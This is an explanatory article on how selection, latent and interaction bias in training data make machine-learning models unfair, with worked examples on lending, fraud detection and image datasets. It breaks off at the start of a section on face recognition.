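# Selection, latent and interaction bias in training data, and how each makes models unfair

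## The three kinds of dataset bias

Machine learning builds a computer program, called a model, from examples instead of hand-written rules. To predict who will repay a loan, for example, a bank can collect records of past borrowers, label each one as repaid or not repaid, and use a fitting procedure to find a formula that reproduces the labels. These records are the training data. Because the formula is derived from them, it can pick up their faults, and if those faults affect some groups of people more than others, the model may treat those groups unfairly.

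The word "bias" has two senses in this field, and people switch between them. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the statistical sense of an error that pushes systematically in one direction, unlike random error, which balances out on average. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) uses an older, moral sense. It draws on a framework that Batya Friedman had developed with Helen Nissenbaum, and reserves the word for systematic and unfair discrimination. On this definition, a systematic error counts as bias only if it leads to an unfair outcome. A lopsided dataset is therefore biased in the statistical sense as soon as someone compiles it, but whether it is biased in the moral sense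 depends on how it later affects people.

### Fitting a model and counting its errors

Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, write the usual fitting procedure as a minimisation. Each example $i$ has a list of features $x_i$ (income, credit history) and a label $y_i$ (say 1 for repaid and 0 for not repaid). For any candidate formula $f$, the loss adds up the squared gaps between predictions and labels:

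$$L(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

Training is a search through a family of formulas for the one with the smallest loss. Dividing the sum by $N$ gives the average error and doesn't change which formula has the smallest loss.

The sum in this expression counts every example once, so a group that supplies 5% of the examples supplies 5% of the terms, and a formula can do badly on that group without raising the total much. The loss also measures error only against the label $y_i$, so if a clerk mislabelled a record, a formula that reproduces the mistake gets a lower loss than one that corrects it.

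The fitted model typically produces a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a yes. Anyone checking for unfairness can then compare rates between groups. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the model marks negative. For the bank, these are applicants who would have repaid but whom the model turns down. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model marks positive, meaning applicants who would have defaulted but whom the model approves. Applicants have reason to worry about false negatives, and lenders about false positives. Demographic parity ignores errors and requires only that each group receive the positive outcome at the same rate.

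Suppose the bank's model scores 100 applicants from each of three groups (the figures are invented):

| Group | Would repay | Of these, refused | Would default | Of these, approved | False negative rate | False positive rate | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 50 | 15 | 50 | 15 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 10% | 26% |

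The model approves half of group A and half of group B, so demographic parity holds between them, but it turns down creditworthy people from B three times as often. Groups A and C have the same error rates but very different approval rates, because fewer people in C would repay. Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, call this match in error rates equalized odds, one of ten fairness definitions they collect. They also report a proof that some of the definitions conflict. If a score is calibrated, a given value means the same probability in every group. Except in special cases, a calibrated score cannot also have balanced errors across groups, so anyone who calls a model fair has to say which measure they are using.

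The table also treats "would repay" as known, but a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In practice, people compute error rates against recorded labels, so the rates are only as reliable as the labels.

### Google's three categories

In 2017 Google released a short explainer video that grouped the ways bias enters a model into three kinds. Quartz's *Google explains how artificial intelligence becomes biased against women and minorities* summarised them with the video's examples.

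Selection bias is a skew in the choice of people or cases included in a dataset. If the data over-represents one population, the model works better for that population at the expense of others. Quartz gives the example of an image-recognition system that is trained only on white people and then picks white winners when it judges beauty contests. Latent bias is past inequality or stereotypes reflected in the content of the data. For example, a model learns to link "doctor" with men because stock photographs mostly show doctors as men. Latent bias can remain even when the sample is perfectly fair, since a complete archive of the famous scientists of 1850 would still consist almost entirely of men.

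Interaction bias enters when users' behaviour, or their responses to a model, becomes training data. In Google's example, users asked to draw a shoe drew men's shoes, and the system failed to recognise high heels. Something similar happened in the online drawing game *Quick, Draw!*. Google Design's *Fair Is Not the Default*, an essay by a Google designer, reports that most early players drew something like a sneaker and that the model could not recognise other types of shoe, though a caption in the essay says only that it performed less well on certain styles. The team then sought out drawings of the missing kinds, and performance "improved dramatically", but the essay gives no figures.

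Google News Initiative's *Bias in Machine Learning*, a later lesson for journalists, also uses the shoe example to illustrate interaction bias, but its version doesn't involve users. Someone trains a model on a dataset made up mostly of sneaker pictures, and the model does not learn that high heels are shoes. This is selection bias by the lesson's own definition, which appears a few lines later with an example about faces.

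Selection bias and interaction bias are easy to confuse because "selection bias" describes the state of a dataset, while "interaction bias" describes one way a dataset can get into that state. The sneaker drawings were an instance of both. Adding examples of what was missing worked for the game, and it is also the standard remedy for selection bias. A separate term for interaction bias is useful mainly when the model's outputs affect the data it is later trained on, which creates a feedback loop. Mehrabi and colleagues give a simple example from the web, where people can click only on what a page shows them, so the items a system displays collect clicks and the rest collect none. If the system is then trained on those clicks, the effects of its own earlier choices look like public taste. Nothing in Google's account of the drawing game suggests that the model's failures changed what later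 players drew, so the account doesn't describe this kind of loop.

### The same skews under research names

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, call selection bias "representation bias" and describe several ways it can arise. Developers may sample one population and use the model on another, as when they train it on data from Boston and use it in Indianapolis. The sampling may be uneven, for example if only patients ill enough for further screening have records. A group may also be a small part of the population. Pregnant people might make up 5% of adults between 18 and 40, so even a flawless sample would contain few of them to learn from. Calling this "selection" bias stretches the word a little, because the sampling was not at fault. Hellström and colleagues found authors using "sampling bias", "selection bias" and "population bias" for much the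 same thing.

Latent bias has several other names. In 1996 Friedman and colleagues described "preexisting bias", which is rooted in institutions, practices and attitudes that usually predate the technology. Suresh and Guttag suggest that, at least for stereotypes reflected in datasets, this corresponds to their own "historical bias", which arises "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled". NIST prefers "systemic" and gives "historical" and "institutional" as synonyms. Google's own machine learning course also uses "historical bias", and lists neither latent nor interaction bias. Its example is a dataset of 1960s house prices that reflects discriminatory lending. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) uses the same term for a hiring model that favours candidates with experience in male-dominated industries. That experience acts as a proxy, a feature that reveals group membership, so the model prefers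 men even though gender is not one of its inputs.

"Latent bias" is an imprecise term. Quartz describes it as a fault of the algorithm, which "incorrectly correlates" ideas with gender or race. This wording is strange because the correlation between doctors and men accurately describes the stock photographs and misleads only as a guide to who practises medicine. Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues (2023) list latent bias and historical bias separately in *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning*, so they do not treat the two as synonyms.

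The broad use of the term, for any past inequality carried in the content of data, also covers two things that Suresh and Guttag treat separately. The first is an accurate record of an unequal world. Mehrabi and colleagues mention a 2018 image search for women chief executives that returned few of them, at a time when women ran about 5% of Fortune 500 companies. The second is an inaccurate record whose errors fall unevenly across groups, which Suresh and Guttag classify as measurement bias. It arises when a proxy, such as arrests used to measure crime, is less accurate for one group than for others. When the faulty proxy is the label, the result is label bias. Better measurement can in principle correct an inaccurate record, but it doesn't help with an accurate one, where the question is whether a model ought to reproduce the world as it was.

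Of the three kinds, interaction bias fits the research schemes least well. Friedman and colleagues had a category called emergent bias, which appears only once real people use a system, but the software of their day did not relearn from its users. In their example, American educational software that rewards competition puts pupils from more cooperative cultures at a disadvantage, a bias that comes from a change of users while the program stays the same. Suresh and Guttag have no separate category for user behaviour, though they call the whole process cyclic. Under measurement bias, they describe a feedback loop in which a factory site that is monitored more closely shows more errors, and so is monitored even more. The NIST scheme puts "feedback loop" and "user interaction" in different lists.

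Mehrabi and colleagues came closest to treating interaction properly. They drew data, algorithm and user as a circle and put each kind of bias on the arrow where they thought it had most effect. Gavali, Sebastian and colleagues (2026) still use this circle in *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval*, though they remark that its makers had modern, well-documented datasets in mind. When they apply it to a German archive of colonial photographs, they place historical bias on the arrow from user to data, because cataloguers and caption writers are users too. The circle therefore groups latent and interaction bias together, whereas Google's scheme separates them. That seems defensible, since a stereotype in an archive comes from what people once chose to write down.

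### What the three categories leave out

Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of harm. Three of them (historical, representation and measurement bias) cover the same problems as Google's selection and latent bias. The other four come from what developers and users do with the data.

Aggregation bias arises when developers fit one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. Mehrabi and colleagues give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complicated ways across ethnicities and between the sexes, so a single model will probably not suit everyone, even if every group is equally represented in the data. Learning bias comes from the fitting procedure. For instance, compressing a model to save memory can widen its performance gaps, because a model with limited capacity retains information about the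 most frequent features and loses the rare ones. Evaluation bias comes from the test. If a benchmark includes few members of some group, developers will not see from it that a model fails them, and the failure is even harder to see if they report only overall accuracy. Deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem a model was built for and its actual use. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a tool designed to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, which courts may then use to help set the length of a sentence.

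None of these is strictly a bias of the training data, so a list of dataset biases can reasonably omit them. But someone who takes the list as complete may keep repairing a dataset when the fault lies in the benchmark or in the courtroom where the model is used.

### Two engineers and one remedy

Suresh and Guttag open their paper with a simplified scenario about two colleagues. It isn't experimental evidence, but it shows more clearly than a definition would why the kind of bias matters.

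A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks, using the records of some of a hospital's past patients, labeled with whether and when each had a heart attack. She finds that the model has a higher false negative rate for women, meaning it misses a larger share of their heart attacks. She suspects that the training data had too few examples for the model to learn the signs in women. She collects more data on women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which then performs better for women.

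A co-worker is hiring laboratory technicians and builds a model to predict from a résumé whether a candidate is suitable. His labels are ratings that people gave to candidates. The model is much less likely to mark women as suitable, so he tries what worked for his colleague and adds many more women to the dataset, but the model's behaviour does not change.

Collecting more data can help when a group has too few records, but it doesn't correct biased labels. In the heart-attack data, the labels for women were accurate but there were too few of them, so each new record added a correct term to the loss function and increased the loss from ignoring the female pattern. In the hiring data, each new résumé came with a rating from the same kind of rater. If the raters undervalued women, a thousand more ratings only help the model learn that bias more precisely, because the model that minimises the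 loss is the one that imitates the raters best. Suresh and Guttag distinguish a sampling step $s$, which selects people from the population, from a measurement step $t$, which turns what one wants to know ($Y$, true suitability) into what gets recorded ($Y'$, the rating). Collecting more data changes $s$ but leaves $t$ the same. A developer who collects more data to fix a bias has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the measurements are acceptable.

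The two colleagues also noticed their problems by different measures. She saw a gap in false negative rates, while he saw a gap between the shares of men and women marked suitable, which is a failure of demographic parity. If he had computed false negative rates against his own ratings, he might have found them equal for men and women, because his data counts the rejection of a woman whom the raters undervalued as correct. The parity gap also does not prove that the raters were prejudiced. Groups A and C in the table above show the same kind of gap with no mislabelled applicant in either group, so he would need other evidence about the ratings.

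Her case could have gone wrong in the same way. Suresh and Guttag point out that medical datasets often use "diagnosed with a condition" as a stand-in for "has the condition", and that some groups go undiagnosed more often. If the hospital had overlooked heart attacks in women, its records would have labelled those women healthy in both the training and test data. The model could then have appeared to work equally well for both sexes, and she would have had no gap to investigate.

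### From skewed data to harm

Complaints about biased data usually imply that skewed data leads to unequal model output, which leads to unequal decisions, which harm people. People often treat evidence for one part of this chain as evidence for all of it.

Hellström and colleagues concluded from their survey that bias in the process that produces a model may or may not influence the bias of the model itself. Counting who appears in a dataset can reveal a skew, but not whether the skew affects the model. The best evidence that it does comes from controlled retraining, which changes only the training data and measures how the model changes. The heart-attack researcher's retraining and the repair of *Quick, Draw!* come close to this, but the first is hypothetical and the second is described in an essay without figures, so neither can establish how large the effect is.

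A model's output must also be turned into a decision, and this step can add a disparity of its own. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) separates the model's prediction $\hat{Y}$ from the decision $D$, which a rule derives from the prediction, in the simplest case by comparing it with a threshold. Hellström and colleagues describe a loan system that classifies an application as "approve" but still rejects it because the model's confidence falls below the bank's cut-off. Less data on a group normally means lower confidence, so applicants from under-represented groups are more likely to be rejected this way. Often a person, such as a judge or loan officer, is also involved in the decision and may follow the score, ignore it, or follow it for some people and not for others. Suresh and Guttag cite a study of risk assessment tools in Kentucky which found that evaluating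 the system in isolation had created unrealistic ideas of its benefits and consequences.

In one of Baumann's real cases, Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to score job seekers on their employment prospects. It gave systematically lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. Like typical evidence of bias, the case shows the algorithm's output and the resulting decisions, but not whether the lower scores came from a skew in the data or from real differences in how employers treat these groups, or what happened to the people who missed out on support.

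The harm at the end of the chain takes two forms, which Suresh and Guttag take from earlier work by Solon Barocas and others. Allocative harm occurs when people are denied an opportunity, resource or freedom, such as a loan, a job or release before trial. Representational harm occurs when a group is stereotyped, demeaned or erased. Allocative harm gets most of the attention, and Suresh and Guttag think this is because people can measure it and more readily recognise it as harm. It requires the whole chain, because somebody has to decide to withhold something. Representational harm can occur without the third link. For example, an image search that shows a page of men for "chief executive" doesn't deny anyone a job, so an audit of decisions would miss any harm caused by the images themselves.

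## How selection bias leads to unequal errors

A dataset can leave people out without anyone intending it. Hellström and colleagues mention Street Bump, an app that used a phone's accelerometer to detect road damage and report it to the city. Some parts of the city had fewer smartphones than others, so the city received fewer reports about their roads.

Skewed selection can make a model's errors unequal in three ways. If a group is scarce in the data, its errors barely count in the average that training minimises. Scarcity also leaves fewer examples to learn from, so the model's estimates for that group are less precise. And if the chance of entering the dataset depends on the outcome the model is supposed to predict, the model learns the wrong rate of that outcome for the group. Collecting more data in the same way helps only with the imprecision.

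### Small groups in the average

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the error of a model $f$ over a whole population as a weighted average of its errors on each group:

$$R(f) = \sum_{g} \gamma_g \, R_g(f)$$

Here $R_g(f)$ is the error on group $g$, and $\gamma_g$ is that group's share of the population. Training minimises the same kind of average over the training data, weighted by each group's share of the dataset.

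Suppose applicants receive scores that spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both of two groups. In group A the suitable applicants are those who score above 0.5. In group B they are those who score above 0.3, perhaps because the score understates what people in B can do. The model may use only one cut-off, $t$. For any $t$ between 0.3 and 0.5, it wrongly accepts the members of A who score between $t$ and 0.5, and wrongly rejects the members of B who score between 0.3 and $t$. If A supplies a share $a$ of the data, the pooled error is

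$$a\,(0.5 - t) + (1 - a)\,(t - 0.3)$$

Raising $t$ changes this sum at a rate of $1 - 2a$. This rate is negative whenever A has more than half of the data, so the pooled error keeps falling until $t$ reaches 0.5.

| Cut-off | Error in A | Error in B | Pooled error, 90% A | Pooled error, 50% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 2% | 10% |

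With 90% of the data from A, the best cut-off is 0.5. The model then makes no errors on A and misclassifies 20% of B, but the pooled error is only 2%. The misclassified people in B are all suitable people whom the model rejects. Since 70% of B is suitable, the false negative rate for B is 20/70, or about 29%.

In this example, balancing the dataset doesn't determine how the errors are divided between the groups. With equal shares, every cut-off from 0.3 to 0.5 gives the same pooled error of 10%, so minimising the average favours neither A nor an even split. A few extra records from one group can then decide the cut-off. At a share of 51%, A gets its ideal cut-off again and B bears all the errors. Dividing the errors between the groups takes a separate requirement, such as equal error in both, which gives a cut-off of 0.4. Even then, the errors in A are false positives and those in B are false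 negatives.

More data in the same proportions would not help B, because the best single cut-off is 0.5 however many applicants there are. The errors arise because the groups have unequal weights and the model is too rigid to use a separate cut-off for each. If it could, it would make no errors on either group, whatever their shares. A flexible model can come close to this if its features include group membership or a proxy for it, and if it has enough examples of each group.

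### Fewer examples and noisier estimates

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the expected error on a group $a$ into three parts:

$$E_a = N_a + B_a + V_a$$

The noise $N_a$ is the error that would remain even with the best possible use of the available features. The bias $B_a$, in the statistical sense, is the error from a model that cannot fit the group, like the single cut-off above. The variance $V_a$ is the error that comes from chance in sampling the training data, since another training set of the same size would have given a somewhat different model. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. More records of the same kind reduce the variance, but not the noise or the bias that comes from a rigid model.

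Rolf and colleagues work out a simple case in which two groups follow the same linear formula except for a constant that differs between them, such as a different average starting salary. Both groups' records help to estimate the shared part, but only a group's own records help to estimate its constant. If $\sigma^2$ is the unavoidable error from noise and $n_g$ is the number of records from group $g$, the expected squared error for that group is about $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n_g)$, plus a term that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. Uncertainty about the constant therefore adds 10% to the unavoidable error when the group has 10 records, and 0.1% when it has 1,000.

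For models in general, they propose a formula with the same structure:

$$R_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

The first term falls as the group's own records increase, the second falls as the total $n$ increases, and $\delta_g$ stays the same however much data is added. Other groups' records contribute little if $\tau_g$ is near zero, and about as much as the group's own if $\sigma_g$ is near zero.

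Rolf and colleagues fitted this formula to five datasets. One task was to classify pictures as showing something that moves by air or by land, and the two groups were animals and vehicles. The exponent $p$ was close to 0.5, so quadrupling a group's pictures would roughly halve the part of its error that depends on its own examples. For photographs of skin lesions from patients aged 55 and over, the exponent was 0.2, so halving that part would take 32 times as many pictures. The researchers warn against reading such values literally, because quite different parameters can fit the same curve. But in machine learning, error commonly falls quickly at first and more slowly as data is added, so a group with few records has the most to gain from an additional one.

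This has a consequence that I think most people would not expect. To minimise the error of the *whole* population, a dataset should usually contain more than a small group's natural share. Under the formula, with the same exponent for every group, the best share of the training data for group $g$ is proportional to

$$(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}$$

If two groups are equally hard to learn and $p = 1$, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the training data. A developer therefore can't assume that the best average performance requires neglecting a small group. This result depends on the exponents being equal, and in the fitted curves they often differed.

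Their experiments also show that the pooled error is a poor guide to each group's error. The researchers retrained the model on sets of pictures of the same size but with different mixes of the two groups, so the changes in error come from the data. Over a wide middle range of mixes, the pooled error hardly moved, while the errors of the individual groups could change considerably. The pooled error climbed steeply only near the extremes, for example when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the pictures.

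Chen and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records, without changing the sampling method or rebalancing the data, the gap in false negative rates between men and women shrank by 40%. Much of the gap at the smaller size must therefore have been due to variance.

Extrapolating their curves to unlimited data, Chen and colleagues estimated that gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and about 8 points in false positive rates would remain. The false positive gap was already about that size with the full dataset (11.1% for men and 3.3% for women), so more records of the same kind would not narrow it. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. They suggest that the recorded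 features may explain men's pay in these jobs better than women's. If so, adding features that better explain women's pay would help more than adding records of women.

Group size isn't a reliable guide to accuracy either. When the same team predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, compared with 71% for white patients.

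In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why a group's share of the training data matters so much in some cases and so little in others. They gave trained models further training on datasets of constant size, raising one group's share in steps from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether they made up all of this further training data or none of it. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its further training included none of them. Neither a group's scarcity in the original data nor the model's initial accuracy on that group consistently predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share.

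The distance between the model's internal representations of the groups did predict it. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers before it computes an answer. If the lists for two groups are similar when the inputs share the same correct label, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other. In a test on handwritten digits, a model was trained to sort digits into odd and even. Colour is irrelevant to that task, so training on red digits also prepared the model for green ones. But the task does require recognising shapes, and training on the digits below 5 did not prepare the model for the higher ones.

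Alloula and colleagues prove a bound for the case where further training changes only the last layer of the network. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any set of representations, given the label. Then changing the mix of groups can change the accuracy on either group by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the change in overall accuracy. The bound shows when balance will *not* matter, but the evidence that balance does matter when the groups lie far apart is an empirical correlation.

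One limitation of these experiments is that the starting models had trained on a random sample of the same dataset, so they had already seen data from every group. The effects were up to ten times steeper when the researchers retrained whole networks or started from scratch, though the correlation with separation still held. The researchers also used coarse groups, such as white and non-white, and they warn that people could misuse the finding to justify not collecting data on marginalised groups.

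### When entry depends on the outcome

In the cases so far, the records of a scarce group have been a representative sample of that group. In other datasets, people with one outcome are more likely to be included than people with the other. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) work out how this affects the rates that a model learns.

Consider people in group $a$ who share the same features, and let $p$ be the true share of them with outcome 1. Favier and colleagues assume that the chance of entry depends only on outcome and group. Call this chance $s_1$ for members of the group with outcome 1 and $s_0$ for those with outcome 0. A fraction $s_1 p$ of these people then have outcome 1 and enter the dataset, and a fraction $s_0(1-p)$ have outcome 0 and enter. The rate of outcome 1 in the dataset is therefore

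$$q = \frac{s_1 p}{s_1 p + s_0 (1 - p)}$$

Dividing $q$ by $1 - q$ cancels the denominator and leaves the odds:

$$\frac{q}{1 - q} = \delta_a \cdot \frac{p}{1 - p}, \qquad \delta_a = \frac{s_1}{s_0}$$

Selection therefore multiplies the odds of everyone in group $a$ by the same constant, $\delta_a$. If entry into the data does not depend on the outcome, $\delta_a = 1$ and the odds are correct, even for a group with very few records.

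Suppose two groups each make 1,000 benefit claims, of which 50 are fraudulent, a true rate of 5%. An agency's file contains 40% of the fraudulent claims from group B but only 10% of the honest ones, which makes 20 fraudulent and 95 honest records. The apparent fraud rate is 20/115, or 17.4%. The formula gives the same answer: the true odds are 1 to 19, four times that is 4 to 19, and 4/23 is 17.4%. From group A the agency draws 11.5% of claims at random, which also yields 115 records, about six of them fraudulent. Counting the records from each group would not reveal the bias, because the totals are equal.

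A model that fits this file well will overstate the risk of everyone in B. A claimant in B whose true risk is 20% has odds of 1 to 4. In the file those odds become 1 to 1, so the model gives a risk of 50%. If investigators act on scores of 50% or more, they will investigate members of B whose true risk is at least 20%, but members of A only if their true risk is at least 50%. Honest people in B will then face more false positives than honest people in A with the same true risks. Adding more data collected in the same way won't correct this, because the model will only estimate the wrong rate more precisely.

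This kind of selection distorts some fairness measures more than others. Under the assumption above, the honest claimants in the file are a representative sample of all honest claimants in their group, and likewise for the fraudulent ones. The false positive rate is calculated only from honest claimants and the false negative rate only from fraudulent ones, so an auditor could still estimate both correctly from the file. Demographic parity compares how often the model flags each group as a whole, which depends on the mix of honest and fraudulent claimants in the file. A model that flags exactly the fraudulent claims would flag 17.4% of B and about 5% of A in the file, and so appear to violate parity, although it would flag 5% of each group in the population. Favier and colleagues prove a more general version of this, so forcing a model to satisfy parity on such data can move it away from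 the correct predictions.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal may be a real case. The tax administration used a model to choose which recipients to audit, then falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud and made them return the money. The system disproportionately affected people without Dutch nationality. Its training data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been more willing to report foreigners than Dutch people for the same offence. The decisions and the harm are well established, but the skew in the tips is only a plausible guess, and nobody in this account retrained the model without the tips.

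The constant factor is also a simplification. If neighbours mostly report people with expensive cars, entry into the data also depends on a feature, and the distortion will vary among people in the same group.

### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

Lending has a form of this problem called selective labels. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it approved the loan, so its past decisions determine which outcomes it can record.

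If loan officers had decided only on features in the file, the repayment rates among approved applicants would still be correct for people with those features. But if they had approved no one below a certain income, a model would have to extrapolate to predict how such people would behave. Officers often also use information that isn't in the file, such as an impression from an interview, and then approved applicants differ from refused ones even when their records are identical.

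Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups have the same recorded features, and 60 in each group would repay (the figures are invented):

| Group | Approved | Of these, repaid | Repayment rate in the file | Refused who would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 56 | 70% | 4 |
| B | 40 | 36 | 90% | 24 |

The officers were much stricter with B and turned away 24 of its 60 creditworthy applicants, compared with 4 of 60 in A. Yet B looks like the safer group in the file, because only its strongest applicants got through. The odds formula also applies here. The true odds of repayment are 1.5 in both groups, and selection multiplies them by 6 in B and by about 1.56 in A.

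A model trained on this file would overrate applicants from B, even though the bank had treated them harshly. The bank might then lend to more of them, see more defaults than the model predicted, and conclude that the model had been too generous to B. The file doesn't show that the bank wrongly refused 24 people, so an auditor can't use it to compute the officers' false negative rate.

Suresh and Guttag note that the label in a loan dataset might be whether a person repaid a loan or whether they received one. Using the second label avoids missing outcomes, since every applicant has a decision on record. But the model then learns to imitate the loan officers, which replaces the selection problem with latent bias.

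Survivorship bias works in a similar way. Hellström and colleagues give the example of judging a bank's fund management by its current funds. Banks often close poorly performing funds or merge them into others, so the remaining funds make the management look better than it was.

### Where the pictures come from

General image datasets are the best-documented large-scale example of scarcity. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years a standard training set for image recognition. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) traced as many of its images as they could to a country. About 45% of these came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They could also locate roughly 2 million of the 9 million or so pictures in Open Images, a newer collection, and 60% of those came from six countries in North America and Europe.

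To test whether this mattered, they asked people in Hyderabad to find online pictures that matched given labels and came from their own communities. They also gathered web images from 15 countries, then ran existing models on all these pictures. Models trained on either dataset gave the label "bridegroom" a much lower likelihood for the Hyderabad pictures than for the standard test pictures, and the ImageNet model often misclassified Indian bridegrooms as chain mail. Likelihoods clustered at high values for pictures of bridegrooms from the United States but varied widely for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan.

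Suresh and Guttag present the unequal output as a result of the uneven sampling, which is likely but goes slightly beyond what the experiment showed. Shankar and colleagues reported shifts in likelihood and gave no accuracy rates by country. They highlighted categories with noticeable differences, but predictions for some others were similar across countries. They also did not retrain a model on a more even dataset. The study therefore documents both skewed data and unequal output without measuring how much the first caused the second. None of the labels were used to make decisions about anyone.

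The skew has persisted in the much larger collections of captioned images that developers now use. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (*Where Do Images Come From?*, 2026) used a language model to extract places from English captions for 20 common things, such as houses and flags, in three of these datasets. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the pictures they could locate, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with its economic output (0.82). The method covers only captions that name a place, and people may name a place more often when they consider it unusual.

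Much of this depends on language. Basu and colleagues found that South America's share rose to 26.4% in Spanish captions. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for WIT, a dataset of images and text, where the United States has 20.0% of the located references in English but 8.5% in a balanced sample of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. A developer who keeps only English captions therefore also affects which countries the data represents, intentionally or not.

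*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy gaps for models of three sizes trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. On Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from homes with very different incomes, the gap between income levels was 29 to 33 percentage points. On GeoDE, a set of photographs of objects from different world regions, the gap between regions was only about 3 to 5.5 points. The models had at most roughly 600 million parameters, so these figures don't describe the largest current systems.

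The experiment also tests whether more data alone narrows the gap. The smaller datasets were random samples of the largest one, and every model processed the same total number of examples, with repeats where necessary. Going from the 1-billion to the 100-billion dataset gave the models a hundred times as many different pictures from poor households, but the share of such pictures stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that scale reduces the disparity, but for income their numbers support this only in the smallest model, where the gap fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points. It rose slightly in the middle one (29.7 to 30.4) and hardly changed in the largest (32.2 to 32.1). If noisy estimates were the main cause of the income gap, one would expect a hundredfold increase in different pictures to narrow it more.

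Other work from 2025 points to modest progress on Dollar Street. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that its new family of models is three to four points more accurate on that dataset than the previous family, and slightly reduces the largest difference between income levels. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested a different task, working out where a photograph was taken, and found an average accuracy of 48.8% for developed regions and 41.7% for less developed ones.

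Part of the income gap probably comes from the labels in the test data. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) relabelled Dollar Street and found that on average 38% of the images did not match their original label. A straw mat could be labelled "bed", and a clay pot "refrigerator", because they served the same purpose. The test counts an error when a model doesn't call the clay pot a refrigerator, though the model is hardly at fault, and such errors fall mostly on poorer homes. When Nwatu and colleagues described objects by their function, such as something to sleep on, the gap between high and low incomes for one widely used model shrank by a median of 6 percentage points. Adding more photographs of poor households to the training data would not remove this label bias from the test.

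Another comparison by Wang and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that selection itself changes performance. Developers commonly use a model to filter web data, keeping the images that best match their captions. Wang and colleagues trained models of the same size on two filtered datasets and an unfiltered English sample, each with 5 billion image-caption pairs. The most common type of filter improved results on standard Western-centred tests, but models trained on either filtered dataset did worse on tests of cultural diversity than those trained on the unfiltered sample. Since the amount of data was the same, the difference came from which images the filters kept.

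## Face recognition, from training images to wrongful arrests

The image tests above did not lead to decisions about anyone, but police forces do act on the output of face recognition software, and some have arrested the wrong person. A common explanation is that the software was trained on too few Black faces. This may well be part of the cause, but it is hard to check for any system the police use, because researchers can retrain only models whose data they control, and the companies that supply the police rarely disclose their training data.

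### From a photograph to a candidate list

A face matcher is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Its training data consists of photographs labelled by identity, usually several for each of many thousands of people. The loss is low when the vectors are close together for photographs of the same person and far apart for photographs of different people. Police will search for people who were never in the training data, so the network has to learn a way of measuring faces that also distinguishes between people outside that data.

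To compare photographs $x$ and $y$, the software computes a similarity score from their vectors $f(x)$ and $f(y)$. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x, y) = \frac{f(x) \cdot f(y)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert f(y) \rVert}$$

Companies often rescale the score, so a threshold of 0.8 in one product doesn't correspond to 0.8 in another.

Verification compares two photographs, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against the picture in the passport. Identification compares one photograph, the probe, with a gallery of known people. Police mostly need identification, because they have a picture of a suspect and no name. The software ranks the gallery by similarity to the probe and returns the best matches as a candidate list. An operator can limit the list to a fixed number of people, to scores above a threshold, or both. With no threshold, the search always returns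 somebody, even if the person in the probe isn't in the gallery.

A search produces a false positive when the person in the probe is absent from the gallery but somebody else scores above the threshold. The false positive rate is how often this happens among searches for people who are not in the gallery. The mistake harms the similar-looking person in the gallery, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the probe, who may be the actual offender.

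### How scarcity could crowd faces together

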